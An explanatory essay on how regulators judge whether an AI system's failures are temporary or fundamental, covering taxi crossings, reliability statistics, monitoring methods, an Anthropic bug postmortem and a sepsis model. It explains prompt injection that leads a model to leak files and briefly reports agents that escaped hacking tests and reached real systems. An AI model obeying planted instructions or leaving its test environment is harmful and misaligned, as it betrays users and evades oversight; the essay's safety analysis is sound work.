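# Telling a temporary shortfall from a fundamental safety problem when deciding whether to restrict an AI system

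## What the regulator has to decide

When an AI system fails in use, the authority that licensed it has to judge whether the failure is temporary. Road regulators face this question with driverless cars, medical regulators with diagnostic software, and a growing number of public bodies with large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and software agents. The regulator may need to suspend the system only briefly, or not at all, if a repair or more experience will remove the failure. But if the failure will recur in every version fit for the same job, waiting for a repair only adds to the harm.

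Suppose a city has licensed a fleet of driverless taxis. In a year the cars drive 20 million miles and injure people half as often per mile as human drivers do. But five times a car has followed slow traffic onto a level crossing and stopped on the rails, though no train came. The developer says it understands the fault and promises new software in eight weeks. The regulator can let the fleet run, keep it away from level crossings, stop it until the software arrives, or revoke the licence.

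### Two failure rates

All five failures happened at level crossings, so the good overall record is not enough to decide the case. The regulator needs to count the failures against the right *exposure*, the amount of use in which they could have occurred. If the cars went over level crossings a million times in the year, the present failure rate is 5 per million crossings. The true rate could be well above or below that, because five events are few, but this example treats it as known for the moment. The example also assumes that the tolerable level, the rate the regulator would accept in lasting use, is 1 per million crossings.

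The present rate describes the cars as they are now. The *residual failure rate* is the rate that would remain after the developer had repaired every fault it could, as well as it could. A *temporary shortfall* is a failure rate above the tolerable level that feasible repair, data or experience would bring below that level for the same use. A *fundamental safety problem* is a failure rate that would stay above the tolerable level for the same use even after every feasible repair. The taxis have a temporary shortfall if their residual rate is 0.5 per million and a fundamental safety problem if it is 3 per million, but the five incidents look the same in both cases.

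A repair can be any change meant to remove a failure mode (one recognisable way of failing), including a new operating rule. But to show that the flaw was temporary, the repair must work for the same use. A rule that bans the taxis from level crossings cannot show this, because it removes the failures by narrowing the use.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a handbook on managing the reliability of new equipment, gives a simple way to estimate a residual failure rate. It divides failure modes into those the developer will correct and those the developer will leave alone. Two fractions then determine how low the failure rate can go: the share *s* of the initial rate that comes from modes the developer will correct, and the average fraction *e* by which a correction lowers a mode's rate.

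residual rate = initial rate × (1 − *s* × *e*)

One planning example in the handbook sets *s* at 0.95 and *e* at 0.80, which leaves 24% of the initial rate. If the stops on the rails have several causes and the same fractions apply to them, the rate falls from 5 to 1.2 per million crossings, slightly above the tolerable level, and the taxis have a fundamental safety problem. If *e* is 0.90 instead, the rate falls to about 0.7 and the shortfall is temporary, so changing one engineering estimate reverses the diagnosis. Even 0.7 is optimistic, because the formula gives the lowest rate achievable in theory. As a rule of thumb, the US Department of Defense advises a well-managed programme to aim for 60% to 80% of the longest achievable time between failures. With *e* at 0.90, that means between 0.9 and 1.2 failures per million crossings, a range that includes the tolerable level.

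The number of faults repaired does not show how far the failure rate has fallen. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years, on average. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

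A regulator has to judge separately how dangerous a flaw is today and how long it will last. The tolerable level applies to lasting use, and a regulator may accept more risk for a few weeks because stopping a service also has drawbacks. In eight weeks the taxis would make roughly 160,000 crossings. The expected number of stops on the rails would be 0.8 at 5 failures per million crossings and 32 at 200 per million. At the higher rate, few regulators would wait for the new software, even if they were sure it would work. The table gives each case's present and residual failure rates per million crossings.

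| | Bearable for the next eight weeks | Too dangerous for the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair will bring the rate below 1** | 5 now, 0.5 after repair. Temporary shortfall: the fleet can run, with a date for the repair | 200 now, 0.5 after repair. Temporary shortfall: the cars should stop using crossings until the repair works |
| **No feasible repair will remove the flaw** | 0.5 now, 0.5 for good. A permanent flaw, but a tolerable one | 200 now, 50 after every repair. Fundamental safety problem: the cars should not use crossings |

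A fleet that goes from 5 to 3 fits the table badly, because its rate is tolerable for eight weeks but not permanently. The diagnosis matters most here, since the promised repair is the only reason to leave the cars on the crossings.

### Why one flaw can get different verdicts

A verdict that software is safe or unsafe applies only to an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the regulator allows the system to work, such as city streets but not freeways. Zhao points out that two people can run the same program, and one will keep meeting the inputs that trigger a fault while the other hardly ever does. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the easier test nine times in ten would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. *Reliability Growth*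 (2015), the National Research Council's review of American defence testing, describes a similar effect in machinery. If engineers test a system first in the cold and then in the heat, its reliability may fall between the tests even though it has fewer faults than before.

The tolerable level also varies with the use, and language models are the clearest case. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, CV or other text that a model reads, and the model may carry them out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this attack with SQL injection, an older one in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can fix the older flaw with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next piece of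 text from everything that came before, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and concludes that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The flaw may well be permanent, but whether it is a fundamental safety problem depends on what the model can access and do. A model that only summarises news articles can do little damage when an article misleads it. A model that reads emails from strangers, has access to private files and can send messages may leak the files. Meta has turned this into a rule for software agents, described in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). An agent that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and sends information out needs a person to approve its actions. It may do any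 two of the three without approval.

The older attack also shows that a temporary shortfall can last for years, because a fix doesn't help until it reaches the systems in use. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but few websites had protected themselves by the time the attacks peaked around 2010.

The regulator also has to decide what counts as a feasible repair. According to the National Research Council, developers leave some failure modes uncorrected because correcting them would be too expensive or impossible, and they can change that decision when conditions change. If the taxis could avoid the rails only with an extra sensor on every car, the developer might call the flaw permanent, while a richer competitor treated the sensor as a routine upgrade. The Council also notes that an estimate of the best attainable reliability may show little chance of success without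 a major redesign. A regulator should therefore say beforehand whether it counts only new software or new hardware too, and by what date the repair must be made. Otherwise the developer can call the shortfall temporary indefinitely by pointing to a better system it might build one day.

### Versions and updates

An AI system also changes after its release, and so do the people and places it serves. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) separates these two kinds of change. A program can get worse even if it stays the same. When the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients in 2020, programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate. An update can also fix one error and introduce another.

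In American medical regulation, a developer that alters an AI device usually has to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the one before. But small changes can add up. Price observes that version B can be equivalent to A, and C to B, without C being equivalent to A. Suppose the taxis start with a failure rate of 0.7 per million and the regulator passes any update that raises the rate by no more than 10%. Five updates that each pass this test can bring the rate to 1.13 per million, which is above the tolerable level.

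A language model service has more parts that can change. Zhao's definition of the assessed service includes the trained model, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters, and the routing that decides how the service handles a request. A change in any of these, or in who uses the service, can make earlier evidence less relevant. A new way of judging answers can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same, for example when reviewers become stricter. Among 53 agent projects in a survey that Help Net Security reports, seven released updates daily or more often, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. At that rate, there would be 168 versions in the taxi developer's eight weeks.

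The regulator has to decide how much evidence about the old version should count for the new one. Suppose the repaired taxis have made 100,000 crossings without a failure. Adding these to the old record of 5 failures in a million crossings gives 4.5 failures per million, as if the repair had done almost nothing. Pooling the data this way also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. But without the old record, the new test is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired cars would have got through 100,000 crossings without a failure about six times in ten. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends using expert judgement to estimate the effect of the change itself, and warns that uncertainty about this effect will often outweigh the information in the old data.

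A regulator should therefore state which version its verdict covers and which changes would reopen it. The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to do this with change plans that it approves in advance. In an example that Price takes from the agency's guidance, the maker of a program that helps clinicians assess skin lesions may extend it to more smartphone cameras after validating them against the plan, but needs a new application to sell it directly to patients, because the agency approved it for use by clinicians.

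### The measures and the two errors

A regulator that decides to intervene has three main measures. A *pause* stops use of the system for a time. A *restriction* narrows its operating domain or group of users. A *withdrawal* removes it from use with no planned return. Legal terms do not always match these definitions. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and "recall" covers disabling a system that customers already have.

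In the United States, a recall can leave cars on the road. When Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles that might slow but not fully stop for standing water on faster roads, its interim remedy was a restriction. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that in April 2026 the company barred the cars from driving in additional conditions where they were more likely to meet a flooded road. Whether a measure is a pause or a restriction can also depend on whom it affects. Waymo's halt to freeway trips that May was a pause for freeway passengers and a restriction for the fleet. According to Engadget, Waymo later began to lift the halt in Phoenix.

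A large advantage of a restriction is that it can be right whether the problem is temporary or fundamental. Keeping the taxis off level crossings prevents them from stopping on the rails whether or not the new software works, and the regulator can decide later whether to let them use crossings again. This only works if the regulator knows where the failures happen and the developer can keep the system out of those places. If the cars stop on the rails because they misjudge slow traffic everywhere, they will still misjudge it on other roads after a ban on crossings.

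The regulator can err by restricting a system whose shortfall was temporary and tolerable (a *false alarm*) or by leaving in use a system it should have restricted (a *missed hazard*). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dilemma for AI policy as a whole, in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

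Acting on a false alarm can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose human drivers in the city injure someone once per million miles, and the taxis once per two million. If every passenger still travelled by car, an eight-week pause would move about 3 million miles of trips to human drivers and lead to roughly 1.5 extra injury crashes. The pause would prevent an expected 0.8 stops on the rails, and most such stops would probably happen with no train in sight. Banning the taxis from level crossings would look better than a full pause, provided the detours were short. At 200 stops per million crossings, the result would be different.

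The outcome alone doesn't show whether a regulator has made one of these errors. A pause is a false alarm only if the shortfall was temporary and the danger was bearable in the meantime, and 32 stops on the rails in eight weeks would not have been bearable. If the new software works, the developer will say the pause was a mistake, and has an obvious reason to say so, but the pause would still not have been a false alarm. Likewise, a regulator that left such a fleet running would have missed a hazard even if no train happened to arrive while a vehicle was stopped on the rails.

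## Checking that the shortfall is real

In the taxi example, the rate of 5 stops per million crossings was given, but a real regulator has only the five incidents. They could be due to bad luck, heavier use, or the developer starting to report events it used to ignore. The regulator should rule out these explanations before it looks for a fault.

### Counts, exposure and reporting

More use produces more failures even if the system stays the same. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

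Both sides of a comparison also need the same unit. Crashes in American police reports involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so human drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so Waymo compares itself with the vehicle figure. If it used the crash figure of 1.9 instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash about 70% more often.

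Reporting rules can also affect a measured rate. American operators of driverless cars must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects its human benchmark for these missing reports and finds that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction, the difference would be about 74%.

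A regulator can detect a change in reporting by comparing events that someone must judge whether to report with events that leave a mechanical record. If reports of minor scrapes double while airbag deployments per mile stay level, the developer has probably begun to report more. If both double, the cars are probably crashing more often.

### What chance can produce

When failures happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. If λ is the failure rate and *t* the exposure, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

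P(*k*) = e^(−λ*t*) × (λ*t*)^*k* / *k*!

If the taxis' true rate of stopping on the rails were the tolerable 1 per million crossings, they would have only a 0.4% chance of stopping there five or more times in a million crossings, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the five stops. Three stops would have been much weaker evidence, because a fleet with the tolerable rate would have three or more about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for five failures in a million crossings runs from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, so the shortfall looks real, but the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of seven.

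This calculation overstates the evidence if the regulator picked out level crossings because the failures happened there. If it tracks 50 kinds of situation and expects one failure in each, the chance that at least one kind has five or more failures is about one in six. If the danger is low enough to wait, it is safer to treat the first cluster as a suspicion and test it on crossings made afterwards.

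Failures are often not independent either, since every car runs the same software. When three Waymo cars drove into the same closed stretch of freeway in November 2026, that was closer to one piece of evidence than three. If the five taxis had stopped in only two traffic jams, the regulator should count jams instead of cars. At 2.5 cars per jam, a tolerable fleet would average 0.4 jams per million crossings, and would have two or more in a million crossings about 6% of the time. The problem is worse for language models, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again.

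### When nothing has gone wrong

A record without failures is also consistent with a surprisingly high failure rate. The probability that a system with failure rate λ runs for *n* units of use without failing is e^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5% when λ*n* is ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

For the repaired taxis, 100,000 crossings without a failure put an upper bound of 30 per million on the failure rate, six times the rate observed before the repair. To show that the rate is below 1 per million, the taxis would need 3 million crossings without a failure, which would take three years of service. With one failure, they would need 4.7 million. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that answers 3,000 test requests without a harmful reply. Its true rate of harmful replies could still be 1 in 1,000.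 At a million requests a day, that would mean 1,000 harmful replies.

Road deaths are so rare that the rule requires enormous test distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

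Even that is a minimum, because it assumes the cars drive perfectly. If they caused deaths at a rate 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before release. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the equivalent minimum is 3.9 million miles without an injury.

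The answer also depends on how much confidence the regulator demands. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the 275 million miles would fall to about 64 million, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

### What a good average can hide

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That implies about 180 crashes, so chance alone would leave Waymo's rate uncertain only between roughly 0.58 and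 0.78.

An overall average can hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they don't show that Waymo's cars caused the rear-end crashes.

Results can also vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results may be right, because they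 cover different years and kinds of crash.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a separate estimate. Including freeway miles in the overall rate might not have revealed a problem there. Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles on freeways and has 10 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 0.67 elsewhere. Its overall rate would be 0.76, still 80% below the human benchmark.

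Data from older miles can hide a recent change in the same way. In *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the pooled record. Waymo (2026) had also reported 82% fewer injury crashes three months earlier, after 220 million miles. If the crash rate had doubled in the following quarter, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. A regulator should therefore ask for the figures by software version and by month, even though each will be less precise than the total.

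### Near misses

California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after incidents, mostly in construction zones, that had caused no collisions or injuries. Sataua reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Injury statistics could not have supported that finding, but they weren't needed to show that the cars were entering places they should have avoided.

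Waiting for injuries can be a mistake, as with the taxis. Suppose they stop on the rails five times a year and a train arrives during one in 200 of those stops. The regulator would wait 40 years on average for the first collision, which might kill many people. If it tracked the stops instead, it would find the failure mode within a year.

Five stops without a collision are statistically compatible with a risk of harm as high as 45% per stop. The railway timetable is a far better guide to that risk than those five stops.

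Some near misses are stronger evidence than others. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour, and a rise in such contacts may be weak evidence about serious crashes. A near miss is strong evidence when only something outside the system's control, such as the absence of a train, prevented harm. The regulator should also define near misses in advance, because developers have more discretion over what to call a near miss than over whether an airbag opened.

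### Deciding as the failures arrive

Failures arrive one at a time, and a regulator wants to act as soon as it has enough evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for this purpose during the Second World War. It compares two failure rates that the user chooses in advance.

Suppose the regulator would accept 1 failure per million miles and wants to catch a rate of 3. After *k* failures in *t* million miles, it calculates the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the record is at the higher rate than at the lower one:

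(3*t*)^*k* e^(−3*t*) / (*t*^*k* e^(−*t*)) = 3^*k* e^(−2*t*)

The logarithm of this ratio gives a running score:

score = *k* ln 3 − 2*t*

Every failure adds about 1.10 to the score, and every million miles subtracts 2. The regulator then sets the error rates it can accept. Here it allows a 5% chance of a signal when the true rate is 1 (the test's false-alarm rate) and a 10% chance of clearing the system when the true rate is 3 (its miss rate). Wald's formulas turn these into two boundaries:

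upper boundary = ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89

lower boundary = ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25

The test signals the higher rate when the score reaches 2.89 and accepts the lower one when the score falls to −2.25. Between those scores, the regulator keeps watching. Four failures in half a million miles give a score of 3.39, which is enough for a signal. Three failures over the same distance give only 2.30, even though that record is ten times more probable at the higher rate than at the lower one. The table shows how many million miles the test would run before ending.

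| Failures so far | Signal if the latest came by | Clear if no more come by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.13 |
| 1 | – | 1.67 |
| 2 | – | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.87 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 3.9 million miles and would signal at eight failures. The sequential test needs a little over 2 million miles on average if the true failure rate is either of the two being tested. The taxi fleet drives 20 million miles a year, so the sequential test would take about six weeks on average instead of ten.

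The result depends on the two rates the regulator chose. If the true rate is 2 per million, the test takes longer and signals only about half the time. The test also relies on the Poisson model, so one traffic jam that catches three cars early on can trigger a signal. And a correct signal shows only that the present rate is too high, so restricting the fleet could still be a false alarm if the shortfall was temporary and tolerable.

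Wald's test is also badly suited to a system that changes partway through. A fleet that has driven a million miles without a failure has a score of −2. If an update then makes the cars dangerous, the next two failures do little more than bring the score back to zero. Factories have long used a variant called the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, in which the score never falls below zero. The chart reacts faster to a change, but it will eventually give a false signal if it runs long enough. Its user therefore chooses an average time between false signals instead of a single 5% risk.

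### Looking at the data repeatedly

The 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test applies only if the data are tested once. If a regulator tests each month's failures separately, it has up to a 46% chance of at least one false signal in a year, even if the system never changes. Testing all the data collected so far each time carries a lower risk, because successive tests share most of their data. But testing at ten evenly spaced points still raises the error rate of a standard two-sided test from 5% to about 19%, and further tests raise it more.

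A regulator that restricts a system the first time a weekly figure crosses the threshold can mistake chance variation for a real change without noticing. A developer can make the same mistake by checking a repaired system every day and announcing success on the first good result.

A regulator can check the record after every mile, indefinitely, and keep its risk of a false signal at or below 5% if it signals only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 1 per million, the ratio, 3^*k* e^(−2*t*), averages exactly 1 over all possible records, whatever the distance driven. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the play goes on. Using this threshold moves the score's boundary from 2.89 to 3.00, and four failures in half a million miles still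 cross it.

Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*. They protect only against errors due to chance. A new reporting rule or a failure mode chosen after the event can distort their results as easily as those of any other test.

Language models pose a further difficulty because someone has to judge whether each answer was a failure, and people can check only a small share. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones. It gives a lower bound on the system's running risk that stays valid under continuous monitoring. When this bound rises above the tolerable level, the regulator has good evidence of a real shortfall.

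### What newer monitoring models assume

Banerjee and Raju propose a more ambitious model, CENTRY, which monitors an AI system's inputs and outputs, predicts the next interaction, and measures how improbable the actual one was. It then estimates how much of the risk comes from the system's data, hardware or model, and can change how the system uses them.

In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines normally gives a cautious reply, with a source or a suggestion to consult someone. CENTRY assigns this a probability of 96%. When the assistant replies confidently without a source, the surprise score is −ln 0.04, or 3.22, which exceeds the example's threshold of 2.50. But an unchanged assistant would give such a reply about once in 25 answers, so a single one is no evidence that anything has changed. They therefore use surprise only to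 decide what to investigate, and base interventions on the estimated risks.

Those estimates rest on strong assumptions. The monitor must observe every interaction, the underlying risks must change more slowly than the interactions do, and, for the safety guarantees to hold, the estimated probabilities of exceeding a risk limit must be accurate to within a known margin. The limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a change applies only if the time of the change and the new conditions are already known, and a regulator usually has to find out both.

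CENTRY's limit on false alarms applies to each time step separately and assumes a stable system whose estimated risk follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. With a threshold three standard deviations above normal, the limit is about 0.6% per step, which allows five or six false alarms on average over 1,000 steps. This is much weaker than the anytime-valid guarantee, which covers the whole period.

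Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark data. They suggest deliberately degrading one component, such as data quality, and checking whether the corresponding estimate rises while the others stay steady. Until someone does this for a given system, a regulator could use CENTRY's warnings to decide where to look, but would still need counted failures and a known exposure to confirm a shortfall.

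## Finding the cause

Once the regulator knows the shortfall is real, it has to find the cause, which determines what a repair would have to change. If the taxis stop on the rails because of a faulty setting in a recent update, the developer can restore the old setting within days, but if the cars' sensors cannot detect a queue beyond the vehicle in front, new software may not be enough.

### Where the failure arises

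Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, divide failures into four levels. The table applies them to the taxis.

| Level | What fails | How it could leave a taxi on the rails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or the software around it | The car misjudges its distance from the vehicle in front | Retraining, or a better sensor |
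| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of observing, deciding, acting and checking | The car enters without checking for space beyond the rails | A rule that it waits for a clear exit |
| 3. Conduct | The system goes beyond what it has permission to do | The car uses a crossing that the operator has closed to it | A block that the driving software cannot override |
| 4. Network and governance | Links between systems, and the people who oversee them | Shared route advice sends several cars into one jam, and nobody at the control centre reacts | Limits on routing, and more staff |

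A severe incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) that escaped from tests of their hacking ability. The agents found an open network route, had no rule to stop them carrying on outside the test environment, and affected real systems without authorisation. The people running the tests had too little oversight. Closing the network route would not fix the missing stopping rule or the weak oversight.

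The component that visibly fails may not be the one that started the trouble. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into a driverless car's object detection and its localisation, the software that works out where the car is. Errors in one module set off errors in others, so the researchers split each module's error rate into two parts:

module's error rate = rate of its own errors + rate of errors set off by other modules

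Suppose object detection fails ten times per 1,000 crossings, and localisation errors cause seven of those failures. Fixing every fault in object detection itself would still leave seven failures per 1,000 crossings.

A developer's proposal to check the first AI system with a second needs similar care. If each system misses 5% of errors and they fail independently, only 0.25% of errors get past both. But agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and if they always did, the second system would catch nothing the first had missed.

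A regulator that examines only the software may also miss the more harmful problems. Most reports about medical AI that reach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concern technical faults. Price notes that reports about how people used a device, or how it fitted into their work, were four times as likely to involve harm to patients.

### Observations that point to a cause

Five observations help distinguish a fault the developer can repair from a lasting limit. None is conclusive on its own.

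| Observation | What it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The failure occurs in only one version or setting | A fault in that version or setting, which the developer can undo | The new version may have exposed an older fault, or the old one may have avoided the failure by doing less |
| The failure is narrow or broad | Narrow: a specific bug or a gap in the data. Broad: a shared component or a limit of the method | One wrong setting can spoil many kinds of output, and a narrow failure can be the visible part of a general weakness |
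| Engineers can reproduce the failure | A definite cause that they can isolate | Lasting limits reproduce too, and some repairable bugs come and go |
| Rival systems fail in the same way | A limit of the method they share, or a very hard task | Rivals may share data or suppliers, and a new kind of system may not have the flaw |
| A known limit predicts the failure | A lasting flaw | The system may not meet the assumptions behind the limit, or may have a way round it |

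How much an observation counts for depends on how probable it would be under the other explanations. Suppose all five stops on the rails came after an update that was running for 30% of the year's crossings. If the update caused the stops, this is exactly what the regulator would expect. If it had nothing to do with them, the chance that all five would fall in that period is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the update is therefore about 410. Bayes' rule turns this into new odds:

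odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

A regulator that started with odds of 1 to 20 that the update was the cause would now put them at about 20 to 1. But if the five cars stopped in only two traffic jams, the ratio drops to 11 and the odds to roughly 1 to 2. The ratio is also too high if the regulator searched many updates and streets for a pattern.

The regulator can multiply the ratios for several observations only if each observation adds new information. A bug found in only one version will usually also be narrow and fairly easy to reproduce, so these three observations together may provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

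Changing one thing at a time gives much better evidence. The developer can run the old and new software through the same recorded crossings, and then run the new software with a different sensor. If a competitor's car handles the same crossings without stopping, that is also strong evidence, because it shows that a repair is feasible, though perhaps expensive.

Failing to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a request to a language model produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, an engineer who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing one.

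### A fault in the service around the model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

On 5 August, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original request, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

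A separate mistaken change on 25 August made some servers pick very improbable words. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was much harder to find. To write text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then chooses among the likeliest. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so several chips have to identify the same likeliest tokens. Some of them were calculating at a different numerical precision, which could make the likeliest token disappear. Engineers had worked around one case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results,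 depending on factors such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

The difference between platforms was the best clue to the cause. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A weakness in the trained model should have appeared wherever the model ran. The dates were also a clue, since each bug followed a change to the service.

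The three bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, so together they misleadingly looked like a broad, random decline. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules kept engineers from looking at many of the bad answers. The company could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

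Anthropic also underestimated how far that bug had spread. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a notice that listed the bug as resolved and named two affected models, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list.

This is the developer's own account, and a developer would rather admit to bugs than to a weaker product. But it gives dates, platforms and the proportions affected, which a regulator with access to the server records could check. It also describes a feasible repair for each bug, including replacing the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient. A temporary shortfall is therefore the best explanation, though a regulator would still have to watch for recurrence.

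### A mismatch between program and hospital

A program can also work as designed but fail in a particular place. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a program that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The program gave alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

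The usual measure of such a program's performance is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Part of this gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program was therefore learning to predict what clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a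 definition that mattered less to patients.

The definition of sepsis alone can change the AUC considerably. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before a clinician had ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected.

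But there is also evidence that the hospital matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread may again reflect differences in method. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

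Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Much of the original shortfall was therefore repairable. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and all four systems had tuned the new version.

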